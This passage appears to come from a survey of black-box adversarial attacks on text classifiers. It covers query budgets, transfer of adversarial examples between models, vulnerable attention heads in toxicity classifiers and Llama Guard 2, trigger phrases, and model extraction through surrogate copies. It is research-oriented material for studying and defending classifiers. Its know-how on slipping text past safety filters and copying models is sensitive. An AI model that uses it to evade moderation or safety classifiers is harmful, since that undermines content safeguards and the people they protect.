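A linear classifier trained on the same data would separate the two classes with a straight line. An attacker could find two points on that line by binary search, which would be enough to determine the whole line, however many training examples there were. The contrast fits Lowd and Meek's finding that linear classifiers are easy to reverse-engineer.

Another result links query complexity to accuracy. If no input is much more likely to be misclassified than the average one, then:

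q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

Here δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the adversarial risk, and C limits how far the error probability of any single input, including slightly altered ones, can exceed δ. With C = 1, an error rate of 5% and an adversarial risk of 90%, the bound is only three queries. With an error rate of one in 10²⁰ and an adversarial risk of 50%, it is still at most about 64. So the result gives real protection only to classifiers that are almost perfect on ordinary inputs.

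None of these figures apply directly to text classifiers. An attacker can't move a review by a small distance ε, and is usually limited to swapping in words from a small set of synonyms. Under the definition, the attacker must also have a plan that covers all inputs once the queries have ended, while most text attacks keep querying the target about one text at a time. For text, the best evidence comes from experiments with a fixed limit on queries.

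### What 100 queries achieve against BERT

*SEP-Attack* introduces a method that relies mainly on other models, but it also compares several query-based attacks, each limited to 100 queries per text. The table shows their success rates against BERT on 500 texts from each dataset. The second column shows how many queries it would take to rank the words in a text of average length by deletion.

| Dataset | Ranking queries | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | BBA | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
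|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 21 | 47.1% | 37.8% | 61.7% | 63.1% | 61.4% |
| AG News | 44 | 18.8% | 23.5% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 33.0% |
| Yelp | 153 | 14.8% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 31.7% | 34.4% |
| IMDB | 216 | 7.1% | 16.5% | 45.4% | 26.1% | 27.8% |

TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BBA use confidence scores, while LeapAttack and HQA-Attack use only labels.

With a budget of 100 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 47.1% of the short MR reviews but only 7.1% of the long IMDB reviews. In tests by Jin and colleagues with no query limit, it fooled BERT almost equally often on both, but it needed an average of 166 queries for an MR review and 1,134 for an IMDB review. A budget of 100 is therefore 60% of the average for an MR review and 9% of the average for an IMDB review.

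Ranking the words uses more of the query budget when the text is longer. On an average MR review, TextFooler has 79 queries left for testing synonyms after ranking the words. On an average IMDB review, the budget runs out before the ranking is half finished, so the attack never tests a synonym. The few successes probably come from reviews much shorter than average.

DeepWordBug also ranks the words first, but then misspells them instead of comparing dozens of synonyms for each. This probably explains why it did worse than TextFooler on MR and better on the longer texts. BBA learns from each query and first narrows the search to one block of the text. It did about as well on IMDB as on AG News.

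The number of queries per success shows the difference more clearly. If every failed attempt uses all 100 queries, TextFooler uses at least 1,300 queries on failures for each successful attack on an IMDB review, compared with about 120 for BBA. This matters to an attacker who has many texts and doesn't mind which of them get through, but one who needs a particular review to get through can't make up for a failure by moving on to the next.

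### More feedback, fewer successes

LeapAttack uses only the classifier's predicted labels, yet it beat TextFooler by 16 percentage points on MR. Its random start often flips the label of a short review within a few queries, which leaves most of the budget for improving the text.

LeapAttack's lead over BBA, which uses scores, was only 1.4 points, too small to mean much with 500 reviews. On the other three datasets, BBA was clearly ahead of both label-only attacks. A random start also uses many queries on long texts. In the earlier genetic attack on IMDB, the random start changed about 20% of the words, or about 43 in an average review. Sending the text after each change would use almost half of the 100 queries, and the attacker would still have to put most of the original words back. Scores help when queries are limited, but only if the attack doesn't use all its queries collecting them.

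The ranking of the attacks also depends on the target model. Against an LSTM on MR, TextFooler succeeded on 76.1% of reviews and LeapAttack on 68.0%. The LSTM is easier to fool, so TextFooler more often finds a working synonym before it runs out of queries.

Training BERT on adversarial examples from HotFlip didn't reliably make 100-query attacks less successful. BBA's success rate fell from 40.5% to 30.0% on AG News but stayed at about 45% on IMDB, and DeepWordBug did slightly better than before on both.

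The exact percentages are a poor guide to other experiments. *PivotAttack* also tested LeapAttack against BERT with 100 queries per text, but the attack succeeded on only 37.6% of MR reviews instead of 63.1%, and on 6.1% of Yelp reviews instead of 31.7%. Each study trained its own version of BERT, and one version correctly classified 85.0% of MR reviews while the other classified 96.7%. *PivotAttack* also skipped texts with too many changed words.

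Factors other than length also affect how many queries an attack needs. In the *PivotAttack* tests, Yahoo questions were slightly longer than Yelp reviews, at 151 words compared with 133, but LeapAttack succeeded on 32.2% of them, about five times its success rate on Yelp. Yahoo has ten topics, some of which overlap, and BERT classified only 79.1% of the original texts correctly, compared with 96.5% on Yelp. Many of the questions were probably close to a different label from the start, so the attacker needed fewer changes and queries to reach it.

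## Which weaknesses do models share, and which belong to one model?

If another model makes the same mistakes as the target, an attacker can look for those mistakes in that model without querying the target. Mistakes that only the target makes are harder to find. How many mistakes two models share depends on whether they have the same architecture or training data.

### Sixty-three models trained on the same texts

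Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, kept the training data fixed and varied the model. They trained 63 kinds of classifier on each of two datasets, AG News and MR. Sixty were CNNs, LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs with one to six layers, which read words, characters or both. The word models started from either random embeddings or public ones pretrained on large collections of text (GloVe, word2vec or fastText). The other three were BERT and its close relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, all of which read pieces of words.

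Yuan and colleagues attacked each model on 1,000 texts, once with PWWS and once with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. They then randomly selected 500 adversarial examples from the successful attacks and tested them on the other models.

Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the adversarial examples. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model a second time with the same settings and different random starting weights. The share of one copy's adversarial examples that fool the other copy is the base rate. They then measured how far the transfer rate falls below it:

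loss(s → t) = T(t′ → t) − T(s → t)

The transfer rate is how often examples made on a source model fool a target model. The base rate for a target is the transfer rate when the source is a retrained copy of that target. Suppose that examples made on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B, C's examples fall 20 points short of the base rate for A and only 10 points short for B. This suggests that C shares more of its weaknesses with B, even though its examples fool A more often.

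The table shows the average loss in percentage points when the source and the target differ in only one respect.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in all four comparisons, followed by architecture. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the attack, and with the genetic search every loss was under five points. A loss that small is weak evidence on its own that models share weaknesses, because it could mean either that most of the examples fool every model or that few of them fool even a retrained copy.

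### Chance in a single training run

A base rate below 100% means that even two copies of the same model don't share all their weaknesses. The results for one of the 63 models, a four-layer CNN with word2vec embeddings, show how many its copies share.

| Target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Retrained copy | 67% |
| Same CNN with two layers | 69% |
| Same CNN with GloVe embeddings | 51% |
| Bidirectional LSTM with the same embeddings and depth | 41% |
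| Four-layer CNN that reads characters | 22% |
| BERT | 12% |

The retrained copy had the same architecture and training data as the original, and differed only in the random choices made during training. A third of the adversarial examples still didn't work on it. An attacker who knew everything about a model except those random choices would therefore miss many of its weaknesses, or expect weaknesses that it doesn't have.

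Part of the reason may be that PWWS stops as soon as the label flips. The altered text then gets the wrong label by a narrow margin, so a model with slightly different weights can still label it correctly.

Two copies of a model can be fooled by different texts and still be about equally easy to attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of options, twice with the same recipe but different random seeds, then ran 13 families of attack on both versions. The attacks' success rates on the two versions differed by only 1.1 percentage points on average. A developer who retrains a classifier may therefore find that different texts fool it, but about as many as before.

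### Why tokenisation matters most

Yuan and colleagues found that most of the models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP" in a news headline that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings". They then replaced "Storage" with synonyms and recorded how far the logarithm of the correct topic's score fell.

In one word-level model, "entrepot", "storehouse" and "warehousing" each lowered the natural log of the score by exactly 4.14, which cuts the score to about a sixtieth. The effects were probably identical because none of these words was in the model's vocabulary, so it treated them all as "unknown". Other word-level models built from the same training texts would also lack these words, and several showed the same pattern.

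A character-level model has no fixed list of words, so it processes "storehouse" and "warehousing" differently. In the character-level models, the synonyms had different effects, and none lowered the figure by more than 0.23. So the same change can remove a word from one model's input and hardly affect another's.

This also explains why adversarial examples transferred poorly between character-level models and other models, in either direction. On AG News with PWWS, examples from word-level models with random embeddings fooled character-level models 21% of the time, and examples from character-level models fooled those word-level models 26% of the time. Among character-level models, the rate was 39%.

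The highest rate within a group, 68%, came from the models that use ELMo, a network pretrained on other text that computes each word's embedding from the sentence around it. The ten classifiers that use it differed in architecture and depth, but all received the same embeddings, so an attack that disturbs those embeddings probably disturbs the input to all ten.

### From LSTM to BERT and back

Transfer is often stronger in one direction. The table gives average rates on AG News with PWWS, with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT grouped together.

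| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial examples made on LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while those made on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Examples made on one LSTM fooled another 44.8% of the time, but that figure is an average over LSTMs with different inputs and depths, so it isn't a base rate.

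BERT's greater robustness explains only part of the difference. If we take the rates within each family as a rough baseline, the rate falls by about 21 points when attacks move from an LSTM to BERT and by about 9 points when they move from BERT to an LSTM.

Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models relied on more words, while the other models often depended on a few keywords. Replacing one keyword can be enough to fool an LSTM, while BERT still has many other words to rely on. An attack on BERT has to weaken more of this evidence, which makes it more likely to change the words that an LSTM depends on.

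BERT differs from the LSTMs in its tokenisation and its earlier training on general text as well as its architecture, so the 19.0% reflects all three differences together.

### Replacement rules that work on many models

The evidence so far suggests that most adversarial examples fool only one model or a few similar ones. But an attack normally searches for any change that fools the source model, without trying to find changes that also fool others. Yuan and colleagues therefore searched for weaknesses that many models share.

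Researchers used six models of different kinds to test word swaps in the training texts. For every word and every permitted synonym, they measured how much the swap lowered the models' average score for the correct label and raised it for the other labels. They averaged these effects over all the texts to produce a ranked list of rules, such as replacing "average" with "mediocre" in a positive film review. To alter a new text, they applied the highest-ranked rules that fitted it, without querying the target model, until they had changed 30% of the words.

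On AG News, the rules fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time on average. PWWS, which attacks each model directly, succeeded 69.1% of the time, using about 176 queries per text. On MR, the rules succeeded 87.7% of the time and PWWS 92.0%. BERT was again harder to fool. The rules succeeded against it 33.0% of the time on AG News.

Three of the altered news items fooled all 63 models. In one, about a decision to cut the space agency's budget, the only change was from "cut" to "contract". In another, "keep" became "preserve" and "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". A reader would still recognise the topic of both items. But the rules were chosen using six of the 63 models, so those six were not an independent test.

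Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested the rules on three models that had not been used in the search. The rules fooled these models between 68% and 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did with roughly 24 queries per text.

A retest in *SEP-Attack* produced much lower figures. When rules of this kind could replace at most 15% of the words and had ten attempts per text, they fooled BERT, an LSTM and a CNN on only 22% to 24% of AG News items, and three large language models (Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5) on 16% to 20%. The tighter limit probably accounts for much of the fall, and the rules also came from a smaller group of models. Some replacements seem to work on every kind of model, but a few of them are often not enough to change a label.

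### Accidental cues in the training data

The 63 models had different architectures but learned from the same texts. If a word occurs mostly in positive reviews, training can lower a model's loss by giving that word a positive weight, even if the word has nothing to do with quality. Any architecture trained on those reviews can learn the same association.

Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation by making a second set of rules from the training texts alone, without any neural network. They measured the association between a word w and a label z by their pointwise mutual information, which they defined as:

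PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) × p(z))

This compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would do so by chance. (Most definitions also take the logarithm.) For two labels, the score for replacing w with w′ in a text with label z is:

h = [PMI(w, z) − PMI(w′, z)] + [PMI(w′, z₂) − PMI(w, z₂)]

Here z₂ is the other label. Suppose half the reviews are positive and half negative. A word that appears only in negative reviews has a PMI of 2 with "negative" and 0 with "positive". Replacing it with a synonym that appears only in positive reviews scores (2 − 0) + (2 − 0) = 4, the highest possible value.

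One such pair in the film reviews was "toilet" and "bathroom". By these figures, "toilet" occurred only with negative labels and "bathroom" only with positive ones. Another pair was "web" and "network", with "web" on the positive side. Both pairs look like accidents of which reviews the collection included.

Rules based only on these counts fooled the 63 models on 79.0% of MR sentences, compared with 87.7% for the rules that used neural networks. On AG News, the figures were 39.6% and 69.0%. Word counts therefore predicted many of the shared mistakes, especially on MR. The remaining difference probably comes from context, which the counts ignore.

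The result would be stronger with a comparison to random synonyms. A limit of 30% allows six changes in a 20-word sentence, and some sentences might get a different label whichever synonyms the attacker chose. Some of the rules also reflect real differences in meaning. "Mediocre" is harsher than "average", so a classifier that responds to the change isn't simply making a mistake.

BERT relied less on these cues, possibly because "bathroom" and "toilet" occur in similar contexts in its general pretraining text. The count-based rules made it misclassify 19.7% of AG News items and 45.1% of MR sentences.

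As a defence, *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) trained a model to undo the changes that attacks on BERT had made to film reviews. Without further training, the rewriting model raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT under attack by TextFooler by an average of 16.6%. This also suggests that attacks on the same dataset often make similar changes, whichever classifier they target.

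### Trigger phrases and a second training set

If models share cues only because they trained on the same texts, a model trained on other texts should not share their weaknesses. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They used trigger phrases, which are short pieces of text that lower a classifier's accuracy when put in front of any input, so the attacker doesn't have to search again for each text.

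Earlier triggers were often gibberish, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and Song and colleagues wanted phrases closer to normal English. They used a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and followed the classifier's gradient to adjust the numbers until the phrase caused as many errors as possible. They excluded a list of opinion words. One phrase, "combined energy efficiency", cut an LSTM's accuracy on the negative film reviews in SST-2 from 83% to 20%.

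They then moved phrases to other models without changing them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the new model lost.

| Phrase made on | Phrase tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT, SST-2 | LSTM, SST-2 | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | 33.7 | 30.1 |

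The first two rows report tests with a different architecture and the same training set, where losses ranged from 14 to 51 points. The last two report tests with the same architecture and a different training set, where losses ranged from 18 to 34 points. On the LSTM that Song and colleagues used to create the phrases, the best eight-word phrases caused losses of 62 points on positive reviews and 74 on negative ones. A large part of the effect therefore remained after either change, though no test changed both at once.

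The second training set was similar to the first, since SST-2 and IMDB both consist of English film reviews. Reviewers tend to use the same words in both, so models can learn similar associations from each. The experiment doesn't show that a phrase found using film reviews would fool a spam filter.

Some of the cues may not be due to chance either. One phrase that worked against positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". The word list allowed "accident", but the word has negative connotations in almost any text, and a model trained on any set of reviews might well treat it as a sign of a negative review.

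Trigger phrases also have an advantage over synonym swaps when an attacker reuses them on another model. They add several ordinary words, so their success doesn't depend on which words of the original text the new model relies on, or on whether its vocabulary includes a rare synonym.

### Looking for the weakness inside the model

In all these experiments, the evidence for shared weaknesses comes from the models' answers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked inside toxicity classifiers for the parts that cause the mistakes. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens. The common version of BERT has 12 heads in each layer.

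They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments people wrote on Wikipedia, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. They altered texts with a white-box attack, then switched off one attention head at a time by setting its output to zero. They counted a head as vulnerable if the classifier made fewer mistakes on the altered texts without it.

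The table shows the most vulnerable head, with layers and heads numbered from zero, and the accuracy on altered texts after switching that head off. With the head on, accuracy was about 0.1% for BERT and RoBERTa.

| Classifier | Most vulnerable head | Jigsaw | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| RoBERTa | Layer 6, head 1 | 71.6% | 24.0% |

The most vulnerable head was the same for both datasets but differed between BERT and RoBERTa. The two BERT classifiers started from the same public weights, which may be why they shared a vulnerable head after training on different texts. RoBERTa was trained separately, so its heads have no counterparts in BERT. In Llama Guard 2, a larger model that Meta built to detect unsafe text, the most vulnerable head on ToxiGen was in layer 1 of 32.

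A further experiment makes it less clear whether this is evidence that pre-trained weights carry a weakness from one classifier to the next. On Jigsaw, the vulnerable heads mainly push the answer towards "toxic", and most of the altered texts were harmless comments that the attack had made the classifier call toxic. Switching off such a head makes the classifier more likely to answer "harmless", which is usually right for these texts.

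When Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised the share of toxic comments in the test from 10% to 90%, the benefit of switching off RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads fell from 87 percentage points to 10, and the loss of accuracy on unaltered comments rose from 2 points to 37. The heads seem to be important for detecting toxicity, and the attack exploits them for that reason. An earlier version of the study listed two different heads for BERT on Jigsaw, both in its first two layers, so the exact location of the vulnerable heads is uncertain.

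Furniturewala and Zubiaga also ran the altered texts on Llama Guard 2, which differs from the source models in both architecture and training data. The texts from Jigsaw fooled it 1.8% to 3.1% of the time, and those from ToxiGen 8.3% to 14.6%. A white-box attack on Llama Guard 2 itself succeeded on 80.5% of ToxiGen texts. The model was easy to fool, but mostly with different texts from those that fooled BERT and RoBERTa.

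The Jigsaw figures are hard to interpret because Llama Guard 2's categories of unsafe text don't cover ordinary rudeness. It recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before any attack. ToxiGen is a better match because Llama Guard 2 has a category for hate. On the toxic ToxiGen texts alone, transfer reached 31% to 42%. This range is more relevant than the average over all texts to someone trying to get hateful statements past a filter.

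### Transfer between decision models in 2026

The newest measurements are of decision models. These are language models that take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The same model can judge reviews, filter spam and sort customer requests. TypeSafe's Jev was the first commercial decision model.

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacked Jev with methods such as TextFooler, DeepWordBug and Charmer, producing 10,093 altered texts. It then tested five other decision models on the same texts, without adapting the texts to each model. The table gives the share of originals for which at least one altered version caused a mistake. The last column counts an altered version only if two separate language models also gave it the original answer, as a check that its meaning had not changed.

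| Model | Any mistake | Mistake with the original answer confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (source) | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The altered texts worked on the other models 56% to 74% as often as on Jev without the check, and 34% to 61% as often with it. The check lowers the measured transfer rate because it rules out changes to a text's meaning, which should change every accurate model's answer. Studies that don't check their texts can mistake these changed answers for a shared weakness. The transfer rates of Yuan and colleagues may have the same problem, since they relied on a dictionary of synonyms to preserve meaning.

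AutoTrust's developers trained part of it to imitate Jev, but it had the lowest rate after the check. A model can learn to give the same answers as another on ordinary texts and still make different mistakes on altered ones.

Transfer also varied with the task. When the models classified text messages as spam or not spam, checked success was 64.6% on Jev and between 10.2% and 43.9% on the others. An average over many tasks therefore poorly predicts how well an attack on a particular filter will transfer.

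### One model, many tasks

Older classifiers were fine-tuned separately for each task, so each task had its own set of weights. Because a decision model uses the same weights for every task, a weakness found in one application may affect all the others.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) searched for short phrases that change Jev's answer when an attacker adds them to the end of a text. One phrase, found using scientific papers and a question about computer science, changed the answer for 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, which asked about different subjects such as sports news and chemistry patents. This phrase was probably unusually effective, because phrases changed only 43% of answers on average, even for new documents from the datasets used to find them.

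Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove inherited weaknesses. *Antares-Smaug* reports that strings inserted into the text succeeded 55.8% of the time on the released version of Laya and 31.2% on a fine-tuned version. But the ranking of 45 attack conditions by success rate was almost the same for both versions, with a correlation of 0.95.

Results from neighbouring fields also suggest that related models share more weaknesses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that strings made to hijack one Qwen model often worked on larger Qwen models but mostly failed on models from other developers. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested three quite different models that judge search results, and found that some of the successful attacks worked on all three and others on only one.

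Defences can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained to resist adversarial examples. The ordinary classifiers were sensitive to different parts of the input, and attacks transferred poorly between them. The hardened classifiers overlapped more in which parts they were sensitive to, even across architectures, and attacks transferred better. The study used an attack that makes many small numerical changes to the input, so the result may not apply to word replacements. If it does, a classifier with a widely used defence may be harder to fool directly but share more weaknesses with the models an attacker can practise on.

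## Can a surrogate model replace queries to the target?

An attacker with a surrogate can search for adversarial texts on their own computer. They can run the surrogate as often as they like, compute its gradients, and send the target only the altered texts that fool the surrogate. This is still trial and error, but it uses computing time instead of queries. The drawback is that the target may still classify those texts correctly.

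Attackers can train a surrogate on texts like those the target learned from, which takes no queries. They can also send the target many texts and train a copy on its answers, which is called model extraction. Or they can combine several models into an ensemble and look for texts that fool most of them.

### Training a surrogate on similar data

The attacker's task is easiest when the surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the target. Guo and colleagues tested this case with GBDA, their white-box attack, which adjusts token probabilities and samples altered texts from them. They ran the attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model they had trained to classify the same datasets. For each original text, they sampled up to 1,000 altered versions and sent them one at a time to a BERT classifier until it gave a wrong label. BERT-Attack, in the last column, also uses the target's confidence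 scores.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before | After GBDA transfer (queries) | After BERT-Attack (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) |

Most successful attacks probably took far fewer queries than these averages. About 9% of the AG News items that BERT had classified correctly withstood all 1,000 attempts. If the average of 107 queries includes those items, they account for 93 of the 107, and successful attacks averaged only about 16.

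The texts made with GPT-2 also fooled three other transformers, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose accuracy on IMDB fell to between 12% and 17%. But the altered texts were less faithful to the originals. On AG News, their similarity score was 0.69, compared with 0.82 when GBDA attacked BERT directly. Guo and colleagues found that a weaker penalty for changing the meaning made the texts transfer better, so the attacker has to choose between subtle changes and fewer queries.

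Operators often keep their training data private, so an outsider may have to train a surrogate on a different dataset. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) used such a surrogate for only part of the attack in *Explain2Attack*. They trained one network to pick out the few words in a text that a second network needs to predict the text's label. They then used the first network to rank the words, and queried the target only to compare synonyms, a step they carried out as TextFooler does.

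An attack that ranked words with a surrogate trained on Yelp reviews needed 874 queries on average against a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, compared with 981 for TextFooler. Success rates were almost the same. TextFooler uses about 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review, so the surrogate saved only half the queries it could have. Its ranking was probably less accurate, since the attack had to change 22 words instead of 19, and it had to test more synonyms for each extra word. On the short MR sentences, the attack on BERT saved no queries.

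*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) removes the target from the search. Its attacker knows only what task the target performs, gets no answers from it, and has one attempt per text. To attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, Na, Choi and Lee trained a surrogate on a different collection. The surrogate was GPT-2 with an added layer of about 1,000 weights, and they trained only that layer.

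The attack keeps the first half of the text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new word, the attack uses the surrogate's gradients to push GPT-2 towards words that make the surrogate more likely to assign the wrong label. It then mixes the altered word probabilities with GPT-2's ordinary ones to keep the text fluent.

The attack's success rate varied widely by dataset. It succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts against classifiers that detect sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% against the two spam filters. Several attacks that query the target did even worse with ten queries per text, but that isn't enough for most of them to finish ranking the words.

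The successes may be due largely to rewriting half of each text rather than to the surrogate. In a test on toxic comments, the success rate rose only slightly as Na and colleagues gave the altered probabilities more weight. The rewriting mostly preserved the correct label. In a small test, people correctly labelled 82% of the rewritten texts from one sensitive-information dataset, compared with 84% of the originals. But changing half the words would exceed the limits of 10% or 15% that many other studies set.

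### Training a copy on the target's answers

An attacker can train a surrogate on similar data to do the same task as the target. An attacker who can send queries may get a closer match by training the surrogate to reproduce the target's answers, including its mistakes.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced this approach with image classifiers that returned only labels. Their attack builds its own training set:

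1. The attacker collects a few examples, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and queries the target for their labels.
2. They train a substitute model on these answers.
3. They use the substitute's gradients to shift each image slightly in a direction that strongly affects its score for the assigned label.
4. They query the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the training set, and return to step 2.

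The new images help the substitute learn where the target's label changes, which matters more for an attack than overall accuracy. In a test on a classifier hosted by MetaMind, the target also misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute.

Because every image produces a new one, the training set doubles in each round. Starting with 100 images, six rounds take 6,400 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduced this by adding only a fixed number κ of new images per round after the first σ rounds. For n starting images and ρ rounds, the number of queries falls from n × 2^ρ to:

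n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ)

With three doubling rounds followed by three rounds of 400 new images, the total is 2,000 queries.

The third step doesn't work directly for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried a similar approach with HotFlip and had little success. They then found that they didn't need carefully chosen queries. They drew words at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary and sent sequences of them to the target, which rated "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection" 77% negative.

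To build a surrogate for a BERT classifier trained on the film reviews in SST-2, researchers sent 67,349 queries, as many as the target had training examples. This would have cost about $62 at the prices of the time.

| Text sent to the target | Answers used | Copy's accuracy on real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Scores | 90.1% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Scores | 91.4% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Labels only | 91.3% |

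The target's accuracy was 93.1%, and a copy trained without any real film reviews came within three percentage points of it. Access to the scores made almost no difference. With a tenth as many queries, a copy trained on Wikipedia sentences still reached 89.6%, while one trained on random words reached only 75.9%.

Papernot and colleagues had tried random noise on image classifiers, and their substitutes learned nothing from it. Pretraining probably explains the difference. The BERT copy starts from public weights that already represent English well, so even meaningless queries can teach it which words count as positive or negative. Krishna and colleagues tested this on question answering, where F1 measures how far the answers overlap with the correct ones. A model without such pretraining scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions, and 55.9 when trained on its answers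 to random words. A BERT copy trained on random words scored 79.1.

Even a highly accurate copy can disagree with the target on some inputs. In the same task, the copy trained on random words scored 78.1 for agreement with the target on real questions, but only 50.5 on new random ones. Adversarial examples are often odd texts too, so a copy's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how useful it will be for an attack.

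### What a copy costs and how well it works

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, measured both accuracy and transfer. They copied BERT classifiers trained on four datasets, then made adversarial examples on the copies and tested them on the targets. They queried the targets with texts from other sources, using Amazon reviews for three of them and CNN and Daily Mail articles for the AG News classifier. The prices below use Google's rates at the time; IBM's were three times as high.

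| Dataset | Queries | Price | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% |
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% |
| AG News | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% |

The most accurate copies didn't produce the most transferable examples. The copy of the blog classifier was nine points less accurate than its target but had the highest transfer rate, possibly because that target was easier to fool. Within a dataset, more queries usually helped. Using five times as many raised the blog copy's accuracy to 92.8% and its transfer rate to 76.5%, for about $35, but made almost no difference on the Trustpilot reviews.

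Some copies needed far fewer queries. The AG News copy still reached 89.1% accuracy with a tenth as many, costing about $11. With the same reduction, the blog copy had only about 700 texts to learn from, and its accuracy fell to 36.8%.

A copy saves queries only for an attacker with many texts to alter. With the 112,000 queries used for the AG News copy, TextFooler could attack about 310 news items directly, since Jin and colleagues measured 357 queries per item. It would also succeed more often, on about 87% of them. But TextFooler needs new queries for each text, while an attacker with a copy can prepare any number of texts without further queries and send each one once.

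He and colleagues made the adversarial examples by using the copy's gradients to find influential words and then inserting typing errors. When they ran TextFooler and DeepWordBug on the same AG News copy, only 18.5% and 25.6% of the examples transferred. Using gradients may have helped, but the attacks also make different kinds of changes, and typing errors may transfer better than synonyms. He and colleagues also didn't test a surrogate trained on ordinary labelled news for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the attack gained from copying this particular target.

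### When the copy has the wrong architecture

An attacker who trains a copy of the target has to choose the copy's architecture. Papernot and colleagues found that this choice made relatively little difference to attacks on image classifiers. Krishna and colleagues called matching the target's architecture "a secondary concern", because the copy's accuracy depended more on how powerful the attacker's model was. Their copies of the 12-layer BERT-base were more accurate when they started from the 24-layer BERT-large.

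He and colleagues' results on AG News show why accuracy can mislead an attacker here.

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

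The copies' accuracies all lie within two percentage points of each other, but their transfer rates range from 27.7% to 59.3%. Against BERT-base, using the larger model for the copy made it slightly more accurate but lowered the transfer rate by 10 points, so an attacker who picked the more accurate copy would have picked the one with the lower transfer rate. Against BERT-large, using a model of a different size for the copy lowered the transfer rate by almost 17 points.

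The drop for RoBERTa is harder to interpret because this study included no RoBERTa copy of the RoBERTa target. The low rates could mean that the BERT copy had different weaknesses or that RoBERTa was harder to fool in general. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by using retrained copies of each target as a baseline.

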